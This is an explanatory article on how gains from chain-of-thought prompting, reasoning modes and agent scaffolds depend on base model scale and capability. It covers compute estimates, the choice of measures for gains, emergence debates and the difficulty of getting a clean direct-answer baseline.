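# How gains from chain-of-thought and agent scaffolds depend on the scale of the base model

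## What are reasoning prompts, scaffolds and model scale, and how is a gain measured?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue the text it receives. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers can get better results by training a larger model on more data, which takes a great deal of computation. They can also leave the model as it is and change how they run it, for example by asking for written reasoning before the answer, supplying a calculator, or allowing another try after a failure. These methods take much less computation than training a larger model, and many of them work. Whether they work better on large models than on small ones is harder to say, partly because "large" and "better" each have several meanings.

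### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that turn an input into an output. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes weights among a model's parameters, the numerical components it learns from data. People use the two words almost interchangeably, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and running the finished model is called inference.

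Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating point operations), that go into setting the weights. For a standard language model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the 6 in an appendix. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation and adds 4 more. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page uses the same rule, but counts only the active part of "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token.

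The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give worked examples of training compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another model had only 600 million parameters but took more compute, about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Base model scale therefore covers two quantities, parameters and training compute, which usually but not always rise together.

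We can estimate inference compute the same way. Inference has no backward pass, so each token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter. The 3.8-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP to write a thousand tokens of reasoning, which is around one ten-billionth of its training compute.

Capability, as distinct from scale, is how well a model scores on tasks without the method under study. More training compute tends to raise it, as do better data and training methods, but the effect varies by subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that, in the latest period it covers, the best models with 13 billion parameters can reach about 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test that relies heavily on knowledge.

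### One problem answered three ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a school arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? When the prompt first shows a similar problem with only its final answer, the model also gives only a final answer, 27, instead of the correct 9.

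In the second version, the example in the prompt includes its working. The model now writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. This written-out intermediate reasoning is called a chain-of-thought. The model's weights are the same in both versions, but the second has a different example in the prompt and uses more inference compute because the model writes more tokens before answering. A reasoning model is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write long chains-of-thought without being prompted to.

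Models often break a problem down correctly but then get the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (2022) addresses this with a third method, in which the model writes a short program and a Python interpreter runs it. For the apples problem, the model could write `print(23 - 20 + 6)`, and the interpreter would return 9.

The software that passes the program to the interpreter and returns the result is a scaffold. Fuller scaffolds run in a loop. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that formats a prompt, routes the model's tool calls, adds the results to the conversation, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. A model inside such a loop is called an agent. If the first program crashes, the scaffold returns the error message to the model, which can then write another program.

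Scaffolds range widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, puts mini-SWE-agent's scaffold at 100 lines of Python, while Claude Code is a commercial product with a permission system and plugins. Many recent papers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Some of them use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble before the run and "harness" for the software that carries it out, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that running systems keep rebuilding what the developers assembled, so the two are hard to separate.

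An enhancement is any method that improves a model's results without changing its weights, such as a prompt, a scaffold, a tool or more inference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider category, "post-training enhancements", which it divides into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating better data for further training. The last of these changes the weights, as do some of the paper's tool examples, so its figures also cover methods outside the definition used here.

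### The size of a gain depends on the yardstick

A gain is performance with an enhancement minus performance without it, in percentage points unless stated otherwise. Not every scaffold comparison measures this. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute only 1.5% of the explained variance in their agents' success to the scaffold, but they compared two scaffolds with each other and did not test the model without one. Their figure therefore reflects the difference between two designs, not the gain from having a scaffold at all. The choice of direct-answer baseline raises a similar difficulty for written reasoning.

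Even when the comparison is clean, the gain can be measured in more than one way. In an invented example, an enhancement raises a small model's accuracy from 10% to 20% and a large model's from 60% to 80%.

| Yardstick | Small model, 10% → 20% | Large model, 60% → 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +20 |
| Relative increase in correct answers | 100% | 33% |
| Share of errors removed | 11% | 50% |
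| Multiplier on the odds of success | 2.25 | 2.67 |

The large model gains twice as much in points and more than four times as much in errors removed, but the small model gains three times as much in relative terms. Their gains in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are fairly close. All of these figures are correct. Points count the extra tasks solved per hundred, which matters to someone with a fixed number of tasks to complete. Errors removed matter more to someone who has to check and repair every failure.

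The share of errors removed has a second name, because errors are also room for improvement. Headroom is the distance between a model's score without the enhancement and the maximum score. A model at 95% has 5 points of headroom, and no enhancement can add more than that on the same test, however good it is. This is the ceiling effect. Dividing the gain by the headroom gives the share of headroom closed:

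g = (score with − score without) / (1 − score without).

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses this measure, though for a method that changes the model's weights, on the grounds that a skill that starts lower will gain more raw points for the same effort. The correction has its own bias toward models that start higher. A ten-point gain counts as 11% of the possible improvement for a model that starts at 10%, and as 50% for one that starts at 80%.

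Headroom also affects gains in ways that scoring alone does not explain. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones. The scaffolds helped most when the weaker model was still making errors that a scaffold could correct. Better models made fewer such errors, and there was more risk that a scaffold would break what already worked.

The order of published results can also depend on how gain is measured. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent can open when needed. It ran every task with and without skills in the same environment. In a harness called OpenHands, GPT-5.5 rose from 51.5% to 67.3% and the much weaker MiniMax M2.7 rose from 18.1% to 34.9%. MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more in points, 16.8 against 15.8, and much more in relative terms, nearly doubling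 its score while GPT-5.5's rose by less than a third. But GPT-5.5 closed a larger share of its headroom, 32.6% against 20.5%.

The scoring rule can affect the measured gain as much as the formula does. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) graded eight models, again with and without skills, on tasks with many separate requirements. Its loose score is the share of requirements met, while its strict score counts a task only if the agent meets all of them.

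| Model and scoring rule | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, strict | 21.7% | 40.9% | 19.2 | 1.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strict | 6.77% | 12.6% | 5.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, loose | 79.8% | 85.7% | 5.9 | 1.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loose | 64.3% | 70.0% | 5.7 | 1.09 |

The paper concludes from the point gains on the strict score that skills mainly amplify strong models. But the two models gain almost the same on the loose score, and skills multiply their strict scores by nearly the same factor. Part of the gap in strict points may be arithmetic. Suppose a task has five independent requirements and skills raise the chance of meeting each one by six points. If a model goes from 80% to 86% per requirement, its chance of meeting all five rises from 33% to 47%, a gain of 14 points. If a model goes from 64% to 70%, its chance rises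 from 11% to 17%, a gain of 6 points. Users may well care about the strict score, since a report with one fatal mistake is of little use, but the strict gap alone does not show that the stronger model follows instructions better.

Random error can also make low scorers appear to benefit more from an enhancement. The gain is the score with the enhancement minus the baseline score without it, so if bad luck lowers the measured baseline, the gain rises by the same amount. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 8,769 SkillsBench trials to check for this effect. The overall gains remained. Rules that used the baseline to decide when to apply skills seemed to add 1.7 to 2.8 points, but they seemed to add even more, 3.5 to 6.1 points, after Zhang and Long shuffled the labels for trials with and without skills. On fresh trials, those rules brought no significant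 improvement. Averages over a whole benchmark are less affected than scores on single tasks.

### Complements and substitutes

Write P(C, E) for performance as a function of training compute C and enhancement E, with E = 0 for the bare model and E = 1 for the model with the enhancement. The gain at a given scale is

G(C) = P(C, 1) − P(C, 0).

Scale and the enhancement are complements if G rises with C, meaning that each adds more when combined with the other, and substitutes if G falls as C rises. When E varies smoothly, as the number of reasoning tokens does, they are complements if an extra unit of E adds more at higher C, that is, if ∂²P/∂C∂E is positive.

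Whether scale and an enhancement count as complements or substitutes depends on how the gain is measured. If the two models in the invented example differ only in training compute, scale and the enhancement are complements in points and substitutes in relative terms. The label can also change as models get stronger, even if the gain is always measured in points. If an enhancement triples the odds of success for every model, one that starts at 2% rises to about 6%, one at 50% rises to 75%, and one at 95% rises to about 98%. The gains are 4, 25 and 3 points, so the enhancement looks like a complement to scale among weak models and a substitute among strong ones, although its effect on the odds is constant. A study that covers only part of the range can therefore correctly report either relationship for the models it tested.

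E is also a simplification, because an enhancement rarely acts alone. On SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without skills scored 42.1% in OpenHands and 43.0% in Claude Code, but the same skills added 11.1 points in OpenHands and 18.2 in Claude Code. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that gains from scaling and from enhancements might interact, but did not try to quantify the interaction.

Measuring G(C) properly requires models that differ in training compute and little else. Most recent studies instead rank commercial models by capability, often without knowing how much compute each one took, and test whether the better models gain more. But a model can rank higher because it is newer, or had better training data or more training in tool use. On SkillForgeBench, loose scores rise with release date by 1.14 points a month without skills and 1.32 with them, so the gain from skills also grows,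 for some unknown mix of reasons. A trend across such a ranking is evidence about how gains vary with capability, but it is evidence about scale only if there is a further argument that scale drove the ranking.

Comparisons within a model family come closer to isolating the effect of scale, because the developer trains several sizes on roughly the same data. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how strongly small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. In both test environments, the larger model within a family was less prone to this, but models of similar size from different families could differ widely. A line fitted to all the models gave 37.6 billion parameters as the size at which the tendency would disappear. Leaving out one model at a time moved that estimate anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and the paper argues against relying on it.

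These distinctions matter for training compute caps, which would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP. (The EU's thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, explained in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, help determine which duties a developer has but don't forbid any training runs.) A cap limits training compute (C) but not enhancements (E), which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as a gap in current compute governance. Enhancements would add less to the capped models than to larger ones if C and E are complements, and more if they are substitutes. One measure of how much of the performance lost to the cap they recover is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an enhancement.

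## Why did chain-of-thought at first seem to help only the largest models?

The belief that written reasoning helps only very large models goes back to the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. The paper tested the method on several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and on two single models, Google's UL2 and OpenAI's Codex. Each model answered the same questions after seeing solved examples, usually eight, both with the working shown and with only the answers. One of the hardest tests was GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps to solve, where only the final number counted toward the score.

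| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with chain-of-thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
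| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7% | 63.1% | +43.4 |

All seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. UL2 barely changed, and every larger model gained. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models of around 100 billion parameters, and added in an appendix that it hurts most models below 10 billion.

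The paper's own results don't fit the 100-billion-parameter figure. PaLM 62B tripled its score and gained more than twice as many points as LaMDA 137B, a model more than twice its size. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, PaLM 62B rose from 7.3% to 73.7%, and even PaLM 8B rose from 4.2% to 15.8%. PaLM 540B gained less than PaLM 62B, going from 42.2% to 94.7%, which left it little room to improve. On two other arithmetic tests, though, PaLM 62B lost 1.5 and 3.2 points. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 gained 17.2 points, while GPT-3 175B lost 6.0.

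The experiment also tested too few model sizes to locate a threshold. None of the three series had a model between 8 and 62 billion parameters, so PaLM's turning point on GSM8K could lie anywhere in that range.

### What went wrong in the small models

Wei and colleagues read some of the small models' output and found reasoning that was fluent but illogical. Often a grader could not extract a final answer, because the text repeated itself or never reached a conclusion. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the smallest GPT-3 model fell from 20.6% to 0.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the model was mostly not answering them. Some of the harm in the small models therefore came from failing to reach an answer, on top of any bad reasoning.

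PaLM 540B solved many of the problems that PaLM 62B got wrong. Of 45 wrong solutions by the smaller model, 20 came from misunderstanding the question, 18 from leaving out a step, and 7 from other faults, and the larger model corrected some of each kind. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6, and answered 8.

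Small models were also bad at arithmetic, which hid some of the value of their reasoning. UL2, for example, often set up the right equation but miscalculated the answer. When a Python program recalculated the equations in each chain-of-thought, UL2's score on MAWPS, a collection of mostly simple word problems, rose from 19.1% to 42.7%, while PaLM 540B's rose only from 93.3% to 93.5%.

### Other prompting methods showed a similar pattern

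In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the worked examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4% for PaLM 8B, from 7.0% to 10.5% for PaLM 62B, and from 12.5% to 43.0% for PaLM 540B. PaLM 62B gained only 3.5 points this way, compared with 20.3 points from Wei and colleagues' worked examples. The model size at which chain-of-thought began to help therefore depended on how much help the prompt gave.

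Self-consistency uses more inference compute on a question: the model writes many chains-of-thought, with some randomness in each, and software picks the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) compared a vote over 40 chains with a single chain. On arithmetic tests, it reported gains of 3 to 6 points for UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, and 9 to 23 points for LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B. Voting can only help if the right answer comes up often enough to win. UL2 scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, whether it used one chain or 40.

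The gains from voting did not keep growing with size. PaLM 540B gained 17.9 points on GSM8K but only 4.6 on MultiArith, where it already scored 94.7% with a single chain. Two 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 also gained very different amounts. On GSM8K the older one gained 8.8 points and the newer, stronger one 17.9, while on MultiArith the older one gained 23.2 and the newer one 3.8. The comparison between models also depends on whether gains are measured in points or relative to the starting score. Voting raised UL2's GSM8K score from 4.1% to 7.3%, a relative increase of 78%, against 32% for PaLM 540B.

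*Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used harder solved examples. Its GSM8K examples averaged nine reasoning steps, compared with about three in Wei and colleagues' prompt. On three mathematics tests, the harder examples (combined in some runs with a vote among the longer chains) improved Codex's scores by an average of 6.2 points, with individual gains ranging from 0 to 18 points. They did not meaningfully help small models. A 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost 0.5 points on MultiArith. Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, lost 0.2 points on MultiArith and gained 1.5 on GSM8K.

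The choice of tests probably made the contrast between large and small models look sharper. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-Bench Hard, which became a standard test for chain-of-thought. They started from more than 200 tasks, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), and their exclusions included every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. On the 23 tasks that remained, GPT-3, PaLM and other leading models could not beat the average human rater when asked for a direct answer. Such a test leaves large models plenty of room to improve. They have much less room on easy problems such as the one-step problems in MAWPS, where PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without written reasoning and GPT-3 175B scored 2.1 points lower with it.

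### Was the jump sudden?

Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent ability, meaning that nobody could have predicted its success in large models by extrapolating from small ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had earlier reported a similar jump in simple arithmetic between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the mechanism. Suppose a model's underlying skill *z* rises smoothly with its scale *s*,

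z = a log s + b,

and a test counts a success only when *z* is above some threshold τ. The reported score then stays at 0 until *z* reaches τ and jumps to 1, although nothing sudden happened to the skill. Marking long sums as simply right or wrong has a similar effect, because an answer with four of its five digits correct earns nothing. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues found gradual improvement in addition when they used metrics that gave credit for partly correct digits.

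GSM8K also gives no credit for partly correct work. A model could therefore get steadily better at single steps before its score rose, which would explain a flat line followed by a steep rise. This explains the losses in small models less well, because answers to both prompts were marked the same way. But those losses were small, and chance could account for PaLM 8B's loss of 0.8 points, or about ten questions out of 1,300.

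Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two broad knowledge tests, using accuracy and two continuous metrics, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. All three metrics began to improve only after the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

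For chain-of-thought, there is more direct evidence on whether weak models can predict the gains of strong ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard test scores for 77 models from 21 families. They found that a few underlying capability measures account for nearly all of the variation in the scores, and that the first of these alone accounts for almost 80%. They then linked training compute *C* to capability *S*, and capability to the error rate *E* on a harder task:

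S ≈ θ log C + ν

E ≈ σ(βS + α).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The values of θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute, while α and β depend only on the task. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves only to models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and reported that they could reliably predict how much stronger models gain from chain-of-thought and self-consistency.

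This counts against the claim that the gains cannot be predicted from small models. On S-shaped curves, a gain can rise from near zero and later shrink, as in the earlier example of an enhancement that triples the odds of success. In a study with only three sizes per family, this rise could easily look like a jump. The equations also imply that the rise does not start at the same number of parameters or FLOP in every family, which fits with PaLM 62B gaining more than LaMDA 137B. However, Ruan and colleagues predict from capability, so someone who knows only a model's size, and not how efficiently its family turns compute into capability, cannot make the same prediction.

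### How the threshold moved down

If the gain depends on capability, anything that makes small models more capable should lower the size at which chain-of-thought helps. One early candidate was instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Kojima and colleagues tested three 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 on MultiArith. The first had no instruction tuning, and the other two had been tuned on different data.

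| GPT-3 version (175 billion parameters) | No examples: direct answer | No examples: "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples: direct answer | Eight examples: chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 33.7% | 93.0% |

Without examples, chain-of-thought added 15.7 points to the original model's score, and 39.8 and 61.0 points to those of the tuned versions, which were the same size. With examples, the first tuned version gained 22.8 points, less than the original's 36.2. In that version, tuning seems to have reduced the need for worked examples more than it improved reasoning. Tuning was also not enough for small models. The three smaller tuned versions of GPT-3 gained nothing from "Let's think step by step", and T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion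 parameters, rose only from 2.8% to 3.2%.

Training on reasoning traces, which are problems with written-out solutions, addresses the weakness more directly. Flan-T5's tuning data included some of these traces. Fu and colleagues found that harder examples did not help Flan-T5, but with the ordinary examples and chain-of-thought it scored 51.5% on MultiArith and 19.5% on GSM8K. Its GSM8K score was higher than the 14.3% that Wei and colleagues had found for LaMDA 137B, a model with more than ten times as many parameters. Fu and colleagues did not report Flan-T5's score for direct answers in this comparison, so the figures show that a small model could reason usefully in writing, but not how much it gained by doing so. Because this kind of training changes the weights, it produces a different model, on which chain-of-thought may work better.

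Developers also began to train small models for much longer. Ruan and colleagues give a common formula for the pre-training loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e.

Here *a*, *b*, *e*, α and β are positive constants that researchers fit to data, and α and β are not the ones in the previous equations. More training text shrinks the second term, so a small model can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less text. If abilities appear at a certain loss, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found, training on more text lowers the number of parameters they require. But more text does not change the first term, so a model that is too small will never reach the required loss.

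The amount of training text per parameter has risen greatly since 2022. PaLM 540B was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's worked example was trained on 36 trillion, or 60,000 per parameter. If PaLM 8B was trained on as much text as PaLM 540B, though, its training used about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the compute used for the 600-million-parameter model. The fall in the model size at which chain-of-thought starts to help can therefore overstate the fall in the training compute required.

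By 2026, models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters were gaining a great deal from chain-of-thought. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 models with at most 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The top third, ranked by gain, improved by an average of 68.9 points on GSM8K, 56.0 on the competition problems of MATH-500, and 26.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. PaLM 540B had gained 39.0 points on GSM8K in 2022, but the two GSM8K figures are not strictly comparable, because the prompts differed and the 2026 figure covers only the models that gained most. The 2026 figure is also an average over about ten models, so it does not show how small a model can be and still benefit, but it does show that a large gain no longer requires 100 billion parameters. Smaller gains among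 the other models are harder to interpret, because many models now write out their reasoning even when prompted for only the answer.

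## Do stronger models still gain more from written reasoning?

In 2022, the largest models gained the most from chain-of-thought. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues reported something close to the opposite in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025). They ran each question 25 times with a single wording of the instruction to reason, and compared the results with those from two other prompts, one that asked for the answer alone and one that gave only the question. According to Ariel and colleagues, the instruction helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models.

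Both findings may be right, because the measured gain depends heavily on the task and on how researchers get a model to answer without reasoning, which has become difficult.

### Some tasks leave little to gain, or something to lose

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's output contained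 an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues also split problems into a planning stage, such as turning a story into equations, and an execution stage, such as solving those equations. On many datasets, most of the gain came from writing out the execution, and a plan alone added little. Questions about everyday life have few steps to execute, so a study built on them will tend to show small gains for weak and strong models alike.

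Written reasoning makes models do worse on a few tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks from psychology that people do worse on when they put their thinking into words. In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and must judge whether a new string follows the same rules. Guessing gets half of the answers right. The last column of the table shows the accuracy each model lost with written reasoning, divided by how far above 50% it scored without it.

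| Model | Direct answer | With chain-of-thought | Change in points | Share of margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.1 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 | none |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 | 21% |
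| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 | 56% |

GPT-4o lost more than ten times as many points as Llama 3.1 8B. But the smaller model started only 3.5 points above guessing, so it had almost no room to fall (a floor effect), and it lost about the same share of its margin above guessing as Llama 3.1 70B did. The strongest model also did not lose the most on every task. When Liu and colleagues asked models to pick out a face they had just seen, GPT-4o fell by 12.8 points from 64.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by only 3.0 points from 97.8%.

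### A prompt to reason adds little to a model that already reasons

*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. In eight models not using a reasoning mode, a chain-of-thought prompt raised average accuracy from 48.27% to 52.68%. In four reasoning models, it changed accuracy by at most 0.51 points, well within what chance could produce. This agrees with Meincke and colleagues' findings.

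Such models can still gain from written reasoning. Preet and colleagues also tested two commercial models with built-in reasoning on and off, and it added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. But a prompt to reason adds little when a model would reason anyway, and so does refining that prompt. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) found that a reasoning prompt with extra rules beat plain chain-of-thought by about 4 points on GPT-4o, on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems. On GPT-5, the prompt with extra rules did worse than plain chain-of-thought, scoring 94.00% against 96.36% on the full test. Both prompts asked for reasoning, so the comparison shows that GPT-5 did not need the extra rules, but not how much it gained from reasoning.

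Models sold without a reasoning mode can also reason unprompted. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GSM8K problems to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with no instruction and then with "Let's think step by step". Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.3% to 81.4%, Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. The three are nearly the same size, so size can't explain why Llama gained 14.1 points and the others 2.3. Mathstral already showed full working when given only the question, so its 2.3-point gain measures the effect of adding the phrase, not the effect of writing out the working.

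Worked examples, which produced the large gains of 2022, even made Mathstral worse. It never scored above 74.2% with up to 16 examples from GSM8K's own training set. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of imitating a style and format that differ from the model's own.

### Models often ignore a request for the answer alone

Forbidding reasoning in the direct-answer condition does not reliably prevent it. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested this on six models with built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A judge model checked any text around the answer for an explicit step toward it. On mathematics problems with open answers, it found such a step in 99.69% of replies, and in 62.00% when the models were told "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning".

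How often replies contained reasoning depended heavily on the format of the question. Under the same strict instruction, only 5.39% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 0.12% of replies to yes-or-no questions contained a reasoning step. A comparison on multiple-choice questions, like that of Preet and colleagues, therefore probably has a cleaner baseline than one on open mathematics problems. Training matters too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that reasoning leaks into the "no-think" mode of models that also have a thinking mode, and they nearly halved the length of no-think answers on MATH-500 by changing the training recipe.

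Lei and colleagues also started the reply for the model, which had to continue from "The answer is" and an open bracket. On open-ended mathematics problems, the average accuracy of four models was 83.78% with reasoning only switched off but 32.76% with the reply started for them, so most of the accuracy that seemed to come from direct answering had depended on written steps.

### The requested and the forced baseline

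Ariel and colleagues built their study around the difference between requested and forced direct answers. A direct answer is *requested* if the prompt asks for the final answer without any working but nothing restricts what the model then writes. It is *forced* if the researcher writes the start of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. Of 20 published comparisons they reviewed, only four constrained the direct answer in any such way.

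They ran both baselines and chain-of-thought on their 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, though the BIG-Bench Hard results exclude one model. They held back a fourth test, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, until they had finished all other analyses. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a score, so they averaged each gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. They then repeated the experiment on six larger models, of up to 675 billion parameters, and on Alibaba's commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max.

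On average, 43% of a model's requested answers ran past 16 tokens on both mathematics tests, and 32% did on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% between models. About two thirds of these long answers in mathematics contained a real reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. On MATH-500, the long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the same models were right 17.7% of the time with forced answers and 46.9% with chain-of-thought.

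Suppose, as a simplification, that long requested answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers. Then, writing *a* for accuracy,

a(requested) ≈ w × a(chain-of-thought) + (1 − w) × a(forced),

and subtracting both sides from a(chain-of-thought) gives

gain over requested ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced.

A model that reasons in four out of five "direct" answers will thus show only a fifth of its gain over forced answers. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions. It gained 16.0 points over its forced answers, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over its requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

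Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of all 36 models on both mathematics tests, but its gain of 2.7 points does not by itself show that the best models have outgrown chain-of-thought. Part of the contrast comes from measuring gains in points rather than as a share of the possible improvement. On the 100 MATH-500 questions that every model answered, Qwen4-Max scored 83.9% with forced answers, 95.5% with requested answers and 98.9% with chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought therefore achieved about 93% of the possible improvement over the forced score and about three quarters of the possible improvement over the requested score.

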